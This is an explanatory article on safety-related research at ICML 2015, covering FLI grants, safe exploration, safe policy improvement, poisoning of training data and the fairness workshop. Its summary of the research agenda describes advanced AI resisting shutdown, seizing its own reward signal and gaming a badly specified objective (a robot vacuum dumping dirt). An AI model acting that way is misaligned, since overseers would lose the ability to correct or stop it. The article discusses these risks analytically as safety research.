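# Safety-related work at ICML 2015 in Lille, a year before the first safety workshops

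## The conference and the AI safety debate in the first half of 2015

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the main annual research meetings in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The 32nd ICML took place in Lille, in northern France, from 6 to 11 July 2015.

In the six months before the Lille conference, AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm or escaping human control) had gained an open letter, a research agenda and a grant fund. The ICML programme included a few papers on learning without dangerous trials and on tampered training data, a workshop on fairness, and a panel at which leading researchers mostly dismissed fear of AI. It had no session or workshop on AI safety itself.

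### How the week ran

The figures come from the programme booklet, ICML's *32nd International Conference on Machine Learning* (2015). Monday was for tutorials, six of them, on subjects such as natural language understanding and policy search. (In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions.)

The main conference ran from Tuesday to Thursday. Researchers had submitted 1,037 papers, and the programme chairs, Francis Bach and David Blei, accepted 270 (about 26%) with the help of 105 area chairs and 786 reviewers. Each paper got a 20-minute talk and a place in an evening poster session. The talks for 268 of the papers ran six at a time, in 66 sessions with names like "Bandit Learning" or "Gaussian Processes II". The other two papers, the best-paper winners, had their own slots before the whole conference. Bach and Blei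 (2015) published all 270 in *Proceedings of the 32nd International Conference on Machine Learning*.

ICML held 20 workshops on Friday and Saturday, each with its own organisers and invited speakers. The workshops on deep learning and reinforcement learning lasted both days, and nine of the other 18 ran on each day. ICML intended the workshops for late-breaking research and new areas, so work on a new subject could be expected to appear there before it reached the main programme.

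### Puerto Rico, the open letter and the grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a largely volunteer-run non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015 for about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. According to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015), relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the meeting, and nearly everyone there had signed the open letter by the end. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, staff at GiveWell, a charity evaluator and funder, recalled trying to work out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with arguments about AI risk. They paused that inquiry when they heard about the conference, and attended it.

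The open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and endorsed a longer document setting out research priorities. It had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. The entrepreneur Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation to a grant programme for research on those priorities, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, also contributed money.

About 300 applicants asked for $105 million in all. On 1 July, five days before ICML opened, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7 million. FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as $7.1 million, though the amounts it lists add up to roughly $6.7 million. The largest grant by far, $1.5 million, went to a strategic research centre under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, received $342,727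 for work on value alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Other grants funded work on formal verification, autonomous weapons, the economics of automation and a code of ethics for AI researchers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked on long-term AI risk before most academics took an interest, received $250,000 over three years. Bensinger (2015) wrote in *July 2015 Newsletter* that the grant would fund three workshops and several researcher-years of technical work.

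### What kinds of problem the agenda contained

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) divided the work into short-term and long-term problems. Much of the short-term list lay outside computer science, such as which jobs automation will take first, who is liable when a driverless car crashes, and whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law. They grouped the problems for computer scientists under verification, validity, security and control.

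Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Engineers had done this for some ordinary software, including a complete operating-system kernel. Russell and colleagues gave two reasons why learning systems are harder to verify. First, a robot acts in an environment that its designer knows only in part, so a proof can't assume a fixed, known machine. Second, learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε" mostly for rather unrealistic settings, such as data points drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Even in those settings, a meaningful guarantee requires a prohibitively large number of samples.

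Validity concerns what can go wrong after a design has been verified. Verification proves that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still misbehave because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner is required to clean up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, over and over. The designer should have required a clean floor. Formal proof can't reveal this mistake because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

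In this scheme, security means preventing unauthorised parties from manipulating the system, and control means keeping meaningful human control over it once it is running. The near-term test case for control was the handover between an automated car and its driver.

The long-term list used the same four headings, but supposed that AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. A system that picks the best actions for completing its task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including people who want to switch it off or give it another job. Russell and colleagues wanted work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist such interventions. They also expected very capable reinforcement learners to try to seize control of their own reward signals. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's preferences from the person's behavior, as one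 way to give machines better goals. The list also included containers for systems that nobody yet trusts and the verification of programs that rewrite themselves. Gödel's incompleteness theorem complicates that verification, because a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, certify the accuracy of another system like itself.

Some people called the agenda anti-AI, a description Russell and colleagues "vigorously contest". A more serious objection was that the agenda came too early. They answered that the chance of human-level AI need only be non-negligible to justify a modest investment, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. They added that confident denials have a poor record. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

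Andrew Ng of the Chinese company Baidu had compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, he argued at a symposium that December that even the best forecasters cannot see five years ahead, so longer predictions are useless. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that complete uncertainty beyond five years also means nobody can rule out general AI in twenty. The reply seems right as far as it goes, because the case for safety work as insurance doesn't depend on a forecast. Ng's point is a stronger objection to particular long-term projects, whose researchers had to guess what sort of system they were trying to make safe. Ng still thought that somebody should be doing the work.

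### FLI and its grantees in Lille

FLI exhibited at ICML, and the booklet lists it as "Future of life" among 22 exhibitors. The booths were in the hall used for coffee breaks and poster sessions, so most attendees probably walked past. ICML's *Sponsors* page shows the FLI logo in the "Supporting" group, the last of four tiers.

There is almost no record of what happened at the booth. Conn wrote one sentence about it, saying that Richard Mallah led it and "engaged with hundreds of researchers about AI safety and beneficence". Mallah was an FLI volunteer with a full-time job at a software company, and he had contributed heavily to the first draft of the priorities document. The figure is FLI's own, though, and some of the conversations may have been brief. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015), from mid-August, does not include Lille in its list of events. Nobody seems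 to have published what visitors asked, or whether anyone took up a safety problem afterwards.

The grantees left more of a trace. Of the 37 people who led the winning teams, four appear in the ICML booklet.

| Grantee | FLI grant | Part in the Lille programme |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | $200,000, anomaly detection and explanation | Invited speaker, reinforcement learning workshop |
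| Percy Liang, Stanford | $255,160, failure detection and robustness | Tutorial; publication chair; area chair; two papers |
| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | $250,000, robust probabilistic inference | One paper |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | $88,050, a summer programme in rationality and cognition | Two papers, both with Liang; reviewer award |

Russell, Bostrom and the MIRI grantees are not among the matches. The match undercounts grant recipients at the conference because FLI named only the head of each team and the booklet omits people who only attended. It also provides little evidence about the effect of the money, because ICML had accepted all these papers before FLI announced the grants. None of the four grantees' papers has a title about safety. Liang's and Steinhardt's papers concern structured prediction and a class of models for it, and Ermon's proposes a method of probabilistic inference,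 which is also the subject of his grant. Still, Liang taught a tutorial, helped edit the proceedings and chaired two sessions, so FLI's programme had already reached an established figure at the conference.

Some of the funded work, such as Dietterich's project, was close to ordinary machine learning. Kumar (2016) explained in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* that the usual training method assumes the world contains only the kinds of object in the training data. A classifier that knows a thousand kinds will force anything new into one of them. Dietterich wanted the system to give each object an anomaly score, raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, and then take a cautious action, such as pulling a car over.

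In early tests, his team gave classifiers objects from classes they had not been trained on. As the training data grew, one standard method came to assign these objects to known classes with very high confidence. Setting the threshold for flagging an object as unknown was the hard part, because nobody can collect labelled examples of every unknown kind of object. The method the team eventually developed uses an unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of the share of unknown objects in it. If that estimate is higher than the true share, the method detects a chosen fraction of the unknown objects, such as 99%, with high probability. The team presented it at ICML in 2018.

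### Counting safety in the titles

Explicit safety content here means work whose stated problem is harm from AI systems or loss of control over them. Titles give a quick first measure of how much of the Lille programme fell into this category. None of the 66 sessions in the main conference had safety, fairness or interpretability (whether people can understand how a trained model reaches its outputs) in its name. The closest was a Thursday session called "Privacy". A search of the 270 paper titles for likely words gives the following results.

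| Word in the title | Papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| safe, safer | 5 | Three on safe screening, one on safe exploration, one on safe policy search |
| secure | 1 | Poisoned training data |
| private, privacy | 4 | Protecting the people whose data a system learns from |
| robust | 4 | Compressed sensing, outliers, decision processes, heavy-tailed time series |
| aligned, alignments | 2 | Comparing graphs; matching words across languages |
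| fair, accountable, transparent, interpretable, ethical | 0 | |

Three of the five "safe" papers have nothing to do with danger. Safe screening is a way to speed up a calculation by discarding variables without changing the solution. One of the three papers applies it to the Lasso, a standard method for fitting a linear model that uses few variables. Given outcomes y and a data matrix X with one column x_j for each variable, the Lasso picks coefficients β to minimise

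½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁.

The second term penalises large coefficients and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Identifying these coefficients beforehand would allow their columns to be dropped, so a solver could finish sooner. The coefficient β_j must be zero whenever |x_jᵀθ*| < 1, where θ* is the solution to the dual problem. θ* is unknown before the problem is solved, but one can compute a region that certainly contains it. If |x_jᵀθ| < 1 for every θ in that region, variable j can be dropped. The rule is "safe" because it never drops a variable that the exact solution would have used, whereas an unsafe rule can, at worst, return the wrong coefficients.

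That leaves two titles, under 1% of the programme, that use the word in its ordinary sense. One is about safe exploration, where a system must learn without ever trying anything harmful, and the other is about safe policy search.

A count like this misses a good deal, including the keynotes. Léon Bottou of Facebook opened the main conference with a talk on "two high stakes challenges". The first was that machine learning components tend to disrupt established software engineering practice, in internet services now and perhaps in self-driving vehicles later. In his abstract, Bottou describes this as costly and annoying more than harmful. It still complicates the verification agenda, because Russell and colleagues hoped to combine guarantees about single components into guarantees about whole systems.

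The count also leaves out the workshops, including the one on fairness, accountability and transparency. Readers also can't tell from a title what a method is for. "Hidden Markov Anomaly Detection" appeared in a session on unsupervised learning, and one would have to read the paper to tell whether its purpose was anything like Dietterich's.

Authors also wrote about safety without using the word, and a search for "safe" misses two such papers. "High Confidence Policy Improvement", in a reinforcement learning session, is about how to avoid replacing a working policy with a worse one. The other paper, on poisoned training data, was in the privacy session with four papers about privacy.

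## Papers on safe trials, reliable policies and poisoned data

Léon Bottou's keynote on the morning of 7 July was about how rarely a designer can predict what a trained model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Several of the technical papers faced the same difficulty.

### Weak contracts and test scores

In the slides for the talk *Two big challenges in machine learning*, Bottou (2015) started with how engineers build complicated things. A car has about 30,000 parts and an aeroplane about 3 million. Nobody could design either while thinking about the alloy of every screw, so engineers work from each part's specification. Programmers do the same. A sorting routine sorts whatever data it receives, so a programmer can use it in unexpected ways without reading its code. Bottou called this kind of guarantee a contract.

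Trained models come with only weak guarantees. A vendor might advertise an object recogniser with an error rate below 1% across 1,000 categories, but that figure was measured on one test set. If a programmer gives the recogniser different kinds of pictures, the guarantee no longer holds and the output may be nonsense. Collecting new data and retraining may or may not help.

The problem is harder when a system keeps learning while it runs, because other parts of the software then influence its training data. Bottou gave the example of a website that models the chance of a click as the effect of an item's position multiplied by the item's appeal. The page has two positions, whose true effects are 0.8 and 0.2 in one context and 0.6 and 0.4 in another, but the model uses a single pair for both, such as 0.7 and 0.3.

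In the first context, two items have true appeals of 0.12 and 0.10. If the weaker item starts on top, users click it 0.8 × 0.10 = 8% of the time. The model divides by 0.7 and estimates its appeal at 0.114. Users click the better item, in the lower position, 2.4% of the time, so the model divides by 0.3 and gets 0.08. The weaker item stays on top after retraining, and more data of the same kind doesn't change the order. In the other context the error is reversed, so whichever item is on top gets the lower estimate, and each retraining swaps them.

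Two competent teams can cause the same kind of problem. For example, one team's code might recommend items, including a few at random to find out what users like, while another team's code chooses fonts and learns to put rarely clicked items in small type. The random recommendations then appear in small type, hardly anyone clicks them, and the first team concludes that it has little left to discover.

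Bottou's second challenge was that most progress in machine learning had come from one kind of experiment, in which researchers fit a model to a training set and report its score on a test set. The score predicts how well the system will work in use only if the test data resemble what it will meet there. Nobody checks this for very large datasets, which machines collect automatically. A system meant to recognise a concept must also handle unusual examples, such as a car in a strange place, however few such pictures the dataset contains.

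He wanted reviewers to demand that authors discuss the limits of their methods, and to give extra credit for experiments that exposed those limits. He also suggested measuring coverage, meaning how many different inputs a system gets right, instead of average accuracy. In search logs, a few queries are very common and most are rare, so a system can have high average accuracy while failing on most of the distinct queries. An attendee's notes, datawookie's *ICML 2015 (Lille, France)* (2015), record both proposals.

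The click example and the two teams were illustrations, and the slides have no figures on how often such failures happen. Two of the Lille papers describe attempts to give learning systems stronger contracts, and state the assumptions those contracts require.

### Finding the best setting without a dangerous trial

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, considered problems in which even one bad trial is unacceptable. For example, a doctor looking for the best electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury has to try different settings, and some of them hurt. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, uses noisy measurements of a reward function f to search a finite set of settings for the one with the highest reward f(x). It has to keep f(x) at or above a threshold h in every trial.

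Without some prior knowledge this is hopeless, because the first trial could already be harmful. SafeOpt therefore starts from a "seed" set of settings that somebody already knows to be safe. It models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. After a few measurements the Gaussian process gives a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting, including untried ones, and SafeOpt forms the confidence interval

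μ(x) ± √β · σ(x),

where β controls how cautious the interval is. SafeOpt keeps the intersection of all the intervals it has computed for a setting, so an interval can shrink but never widen again.

To certify an untried setting, SafeOpt uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how fast f can change with distance. If ℓ(x) is the lower end of the interval at a safe setting x, then another setting x′ at distance d is safe whenever

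ℓ(x) − L·d ≥ h.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the reward can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and its lower bound at a tested point is 1. The reward cannot fall from 1 to 0 in a distance shorter than 0.5, so SafeOpt can certify every point within 0.5 of the tested point as safe.

SafeOpt then chooses which certified point to try next from two groups. The first group contains points that may have the highest reward, meaning that their upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound anywhere in the safe set. The second contains points that may enlarge the safe set. To find these, SafeOpt repeats the certification test with the upper bound in place of the lower one, to check whether an optimistic result would certify anything new. It then picks the point with the widest interval from the two groups combined.

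To continue the example, suppose the tested point is at position 0 on a line, with candidates every 0.1, and its interval is 1 to 1.1. Even a true value of 1.1 would extend the safe set only to 0.55, short of the next uncertified candidate at 0.6, so another trial at 0 can't enlarge the set. Suppose the point at 0.4 has an interval of 0.2 to 1.6. A true value near 1.6 would extend the safe set to about 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. SafeOpt tries this point because it could enlarge the safe set and its interval is much wider. If the measurements narrow the interval to between 0.8 and 1.2, the lower bound certifies every candidate up to 0.8.

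Like any cautious algorithm, this procedure can't reach a better region that lies beyond a stretch of harmful settings, so Sui and colleagues promise only the best setting that is safely reachable from the seed. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and, after a finite number of trials, SafeOpt's recommendation is within ε of that reachable best. They assume that the whole seed set is safe, that L is a limit on the slope, that a known number B bounds the complexity of f, and that the noise is bounded and averages zero.

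Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that always tries the point with the highest upper bound, whether or not it is safe. They also built Safe-UCB, which applies the same rule only to points certified as safe. On 100 random functions, each with 100 different safe starting points, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB rarely sampled below the safety threshold. SafeOpt found better points on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes ignored unpromising points at the edge of the safe set and got stuck. GP-UCB found higher rewards than either, partly by sampling points that a safe algorithm could not.

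The next test used ratings by 943 people for 1,682 films, and counted a recommendation as unsafe if the viewer rated the film below the overall mean. In one example, the algorithms started from a viewer's top rating of 5 for *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the mean, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. The medical test used 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal injuries, in 126 electrode configurations. GP-UCB soon chose an unsafe configuration, while the cautious methods explored much of the reachable set without choosing any.

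These tests support the method in settings that suit it. They also show how much the definition of safety matters, because SafeOpt uses one number to measure both benefit and danger. In the rat data that number was muscle activity, so a stimulation that caused strong activity and also pain would count as safe.

The theorem also requires very wide intervals. It sets β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ), where t is the number of trials so far and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. For t = 100 and δ = 0.05, even if γ is only 1, the interval extends more than 360 standard deviations on each side of the mean. Anyone who wants useful intervals has to choose a much smaller β, and the theorem then no longer applies to the run.

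SafeOpt also treats each trial as separate, so it does not cover cases where one choice affects the starting point of the next, as when a robot drives into a ditch. Earlier work on safe exploration handled such cases by requiring that the system be able to recover from any state it visited. Sui and colleagues gave up that generality for a simpler algorithm and stronger guarantees.

By September, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were using the method to tune the controllers of physical four-rotor drones. The user has to supply the slope limit, and the guarantee fails if that limit is too low. Sui and colleagues had already noted that one can drop the limit and certify points as safe from the Gaussian process intervals alone. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, a later paper, is based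 on that idea and, unlike most methods of its time, does not divide the search space into a finite set of points.

Smoothness is a reasonable assumption for a drone's control settings but a poor one for the AI agents of 2026 that run commands on computers, because a stray space in a delete command can wipe the wrong directory. For the assumption to hold, any measure of distance between commands would have to place the versions with and without the space far apart.

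*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, by Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, was the other Lille paper that used "safe" in its title in the ordinary sense. The user wrote constraints, such as a maximum joint torque, as inequalities on the policy's parameters, and the system had to satisfy them while learning one task after another.

### Replacing a policy only when the data justify it

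A company with a working policy, such as one that chooses which advertisement each visitor sees, may want to replace it with a better one. Running the new policy to test it could be expensive. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) evaluates new policies using records of the old one. The user chooses a performance level, typically that of the current policy, and an acceptable error rate δ. The algorithm must return a policy that falls below that level with probability at most δ.

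The records consist of trajectories, each a sequence of situations, actions and rewards. Thomas and colleagues scale the total reward of a trajectory, its return, to lie between 0 and 1. They then multiply it by an importance weight, which corrects for the fact that the new policy would have chosen the same actions more or less often. The weight is the product, over all the steps, of

(probability of the action under the new policy) / (probability under the old policy).

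Suppose a trajectory has two steps and a return of 0.5. The old policy chose each action with probability 0.5, and the new one would choose them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. The weight is (0.8/0.5) × (0.6/0.5) = 1.92, so the weighted return is 0.96. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's performance, as long as the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might.

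An unbiased estimate can still be far off, so the algorithm computes a lower confidence bound and accepts the new policy only if the bound reaches the required level. Thomas and colleagues tried three kinds of bound. The first, a concentration inequality from their earlier paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and caps very large values so that a few can't dominate. The second, Student's t-test, treats the average as normally distributed. The third, the bootstrap, estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. The t-test and the bootstrap give tighter bounds, but their error rate can exceed δ, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

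With n trajectories, mean X̄ and standard deviation s, the t-test bound is

X̄ − t·s/√n,

where t comes from standard tables and is about 1.7 for δ = 0.05. If no value exceeds c, the concentration bound is

X̄ − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

In this example, the current policy scores 0.5, and a candidate's weighted returns average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If c is 2 and the average and standard deviation stay the same as the data grow, the bounds are as follows.

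| Trajectories in the test | t-test bound | Concentration bound | Policy accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.41 | −0.61 | By neither |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.29 | By the t-test only |
| 400 | 0.56 | 0.49 | By the t-test only |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.54 | By both |

The candidate looks equally good in every row. With only 20 trajectories, though, its apparent advantage could easily be luck, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

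Thomas and colleagues also had to keep the search for a policy from invalidating the test. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance of an error can reach 10%, and a real search covers far more than two policies. They therefore use a fifth of the trajectories to pick one candidate and test it once on the rest. When data are scarce, the search tends to pick a policy that overfits the small training portion. A version with cross-validation limits this by mixing the candidate with the old policy. In an equal mixture, an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.4 will have a probability between 0.2 and 0.7.

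The researchers set δ to 0.05 in their experiments. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the algorithm never changed the policy when it used the concentration bound with 50 trajectories. It did change the policy with 900, or with 400 when they added cross-validation. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. They also ran the algorithm repeatedly, collecting new data with each improved policy, on Mountain Car, a small grid world and a digital marketing problem built from a large company's data. With the bootstrap, 50 trajectories could be enough for an improvement. The algorithm wrongly accepted a policy in under 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never on the other two problems.

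The guarantee for repeated use is weaker than the paper first stated. It put the chance of at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ, which Thomas (2017) corrected to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the limit after ten rounds is 50% instead of 10%, and after twenty it reaches 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. Thomas added that the true risk may be lower. The experiments also used a variant that reuses old test data in later safety tests, which gives each test more data. But the old data have already influenced which policies the algorithm ran, and through them the later candidates, so the proof doesn't cover the variant after the first change of policy. The low error rates are therefore encouraging evidence about three test problems, but they can't replace the proof.

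The method also assumes that the world stays the same. Thomas and colleagues pointed out that companies often retrain advertising policies every day because conditions change. The method also measures performance by average return, so a policy that does slightly better on most days but causes a disaster once a year could pass, unless the reward function penalizes the disaster heavily enough and the records contain one.

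Thomas developed the approach in the dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning* in September 2015. Thomas's publication list shows that the work continued in 2021, with papers on improving policies from recorded data under safety constraints and on high-confidence generalisation. Joelle Pineau, the general chair of the Lille conference, co-authored the paper on safety constraints.

Importance weights become hard to use when a policy takes many steps. A language model that writes 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 1,000 actions. If a new version is just 1% more likely to choose each of them, the weight for that text is about 21,000. A handful of texts would then determine the estimate, so the 2015 method can't be applied directly to the systems of 2026. It is easier to adopt the practice of keeping the old policy until the evidence for a new one is good enough.

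### Poisoned training data

Thomas and colleagues could trust their records because the company's own policy had produced them. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when an attacker can add to the training data. Their example was a program that detects malicious PDF files, but they noted the same weakness in shared spam filters, which retrain on emails labelled by users. An attacker can add to that data by opening an account.

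The detector counts how often certain keywords occur in a file's internal structure. Feature selection then picks the most informative keywords, and a linear model uses them to classify the file. Xiao and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: the Lasso, ridge regression, and the elastic net, which combines the two. Ridge regression shrinks the coefficients but, unlike the Lasso, doesn't set any to zero.

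Their threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers. An attacker might want a small change, such as steering a spam filter away from words that appear in the attacker's own emails. The experiments tested a cruder goal, making the classifier as inaccurate as possible. The attacker could add a limited number of examples but not alter existing ones, and a cap on keyword counts prevented absurdly high values. In one version the attacker knew everything, including the training data. A second version gave the attacker the features and the algorithm, but only a separate sample of similar files in place of the training data.

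Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDFs and used 114 keywords. They trained each detector on 300 files, tested it on 5,000 and averaged the results over five random draws. Without an attack, the Lasso's error rate was about 2%. Adding 75 poisoned examples to the original 300, so that 20% of the training data was poisoned, raised it to about 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Copying random files and giving them the wrong label did much less harm, so the damage came mainly from the careful choice of examples. Attackers who lacked the real training data did about as well as those who had it, so keeping the data secret would have given little protection.

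The choice of keywords became unreliable with much less poisoned data. Xiao and colleagues compared the top keywords before and after an attack, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance, which is about eight keywords for two random sets of 30 out of 114. The index for the Lasso fell almost to zero with less than 5% poisoned data, or at most 15 files added to 300. People often use feature selection because a short list of features makes a model easier to understand, but an analyst reading the Lasso's list after this attack would have learned very little about malware.

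Poisoning affected ridge regression least. Xiao and colleagues suggested that this is because ridge spreads weight over more features, so each training example has less influence on the selection. The Lasso had a reputation for robustness to random noise, but poisoning shifts the data systematically in one direction, and a method that relies on few features is easier to skew. The "safe" screening rules elsewhere in the programme would not have helped, because they preserve the exact Lasso solution, including any distortion from the poisoned data.

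The experiment tested only linear models trained on small sets of one kind of file, so its percentages are weak evidence about other systems. Even the less informed attacker knew which algorithm and features the detector used. Xiao and colleagues proposed designing feature selection with an attacker in mind and pointed to existing work on versions of the Lasso that tolerate corrupted data, but they didn't test a defence.

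Attackers have gained more opportunities to poison training data since 2015, when they needed access to a particular stream of emails or malware samples. Developers now train language models on text from the open web, where anyone can publish.

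## The second workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency

On 11 July, the last day in Lille, one of the 20 workshops was the second in a series called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). It dealt with data that recorded past discrimination, rather than training data that an attacker had corrupted, which Xiao and colleagues studied. A model trained on a firm's old hiring decisions, for example, can reproduce the prejudices of the people who made them.

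### From Montreal to Lille

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first FAT/ML, held in Montreal on 12 December 2014 during NIPS (now NeurIPS), another of the field's main conferences. Their abstract, in NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, presents the workshop as a response to a White House report on big data from earlier that year. The report had warned that automated decisions could discriminate without anyone intending it, and called for more technical expertise to stop this.

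One of the panellists described the day in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in gender, and found that Google showed the "men" far more advertisements about jobs paying over $200,000. The advertisements were actually for career coaching, so the advertisers may have chosen to aim them at men. Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same algorithm to everybody. The panellist pointed out that such a proof doesn't show whether the algorithm itself is fair.

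Kroll and four other Montreal speakers (Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Hanna Wallach) joined Hardt and Barocas to organise the Lille workshop. Podatkovje's *cfp. Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning* (2015), on a Slovenian blog, reprinted their call for papers of up to four pages, due by 1 May. Among other things, the organisers asked what a meaningful formal definition of fairness would be, how to represent the way a model had reached a result, and what machine learning researchers owe to the people their models affect. They also pointed out that measuring a gap between two groups requires knowing who belongs to which, but that there are good reasons to limit the collection of such data.

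### The invited talks

The ICML (2015) workshop timetable lists Nick Diakopoulos of the University of Maryland as the first speaker, on algorithmic accountability and transparency in journalism. He returned to the theme in a Cambridge talk announced by CRASSH (2017), a research centre there. Reporters can investigate an algorithm much as they would a public official, for instance by reverse-engineering an online shop's prices to see who pays more. Diakopoulos also offered a first standard for what organisations might disclose about their algorithms.

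The morning's other three talks came from data mining, where research on discrimination was already several years old. Sara Hajian and Salvatore Ruggieri both linked this research to privacy. Ruggieri spoke about using privacy attacks to discover discrimination, since techniques that reveal a hidden fact about a person can also help an auditor whose data omit people's ethnicity. Toshihiro Kamishima and Kazuto Fukuchi discussed future directions, including recommendation and causality.

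*Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2015), the first contributed paper of the afternoon, divided earlier work into two strategies. Hajian and others had altered the data before training, by changing either people's recorded group or their recorded outcomes. Zafar and colleagues thought this hard to justify and warned that it could reduce accuracy unpredictably. Kamishima and others had instead changed the learning algorithm. Their methods required each person's group when making decisions as well as during training, which Zafar's team wanted to avoid.

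### Turning the 80% rule into a constraint

Under US law, an employer or landlord can be liable for disparate impact, meaning a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the harm is unintended. A common test is the 80% rule, under which the protected group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. If a company accepts 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 45/60 = 75%, so it fails. To pass, it would have to accept at least 48% of the women.

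A learning algorithm can't easily optimize this ratio directly. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of each applicant's features and accepts everyone whose sum is above zero. Training usually adjusts the weights in small steps, in whichever direction improves the result. But most small changes to the weights don't change who is accepted, so the ratio stays the same until an applicant's outcome changes, and then it jumps. The problem is also not convex, so an algorithm can settle on a solution that is better than similar ones and miss a much better one elsewhere.

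Zafar and colleagues therefore replaced the ratio with a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. Their constraint is

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) · d(xᵢ) ≤ c.

Here zᵢ is person i's group (say 1 for a man and 0 for a woman), z̄ is the average of z over all N people, and d(xᵢ) is the person's distance from the decision boundary, positive on the accepting side. If men tend to lie further towards acceptance than women, the covariance is positive. A smaller c forces it closer to zero. Because d is a weighted sum, the covariance changes linearly with the weights, so the training problem stays convex and standard software can find the best classifier for any chosen c. The algorithm uses gender only during training, so whoever runs the classifier later doesn't need to ask for it.

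The covariance is an imperfect substitute, though. With two groups, it is zero whenever their average distances are equal, but equal averages don't guarantee equal acceptance rates. Suppose four men have distances of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four women have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are 0, so the constraint holds even with c = 0, but the classifier accepts three men and one woman, a ratio of 33%. In a later, longer version of the paper, Zafar and colleagues acknowledged that they had observed the link between covariance and the 80% rule only in experiments, though it held well on their data.

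Those data came from a US census and covered 45,222 people. The task was to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the records, 31.25% of the men and 11.36% of the women did, so the women's rate was only 36% of the men's. Zafar and colleagues trained three kinds of linear classifier, lowering c in steps from the covariance of the unconstrained version to zero. As c fell, the groups' rates of positive predictions converged and accuracy declined. They graphed the loss of accuracy but did not state its size. At each level of fairness, their classifiers were more accurate than two crude alternatives, one that shuffled the predictions at random and one that changed predictions for women until the constraint held.

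The longer version adds a test on 41,188 bank clients, which exposed a different problem. The classifier predicted who would take out a term deposit, and clients aged 25 to 60 had the lower rate. It equalised the rates only by moving younger and older clients into the negative class, because that reduced accuracy the least, so nobody in the disadvantaged group benefited. Zafar and colleagues then tried a variant that forbids taking a positive prediction away from anyone in the favoured group. It achieved the same fairness with lower accuracy.

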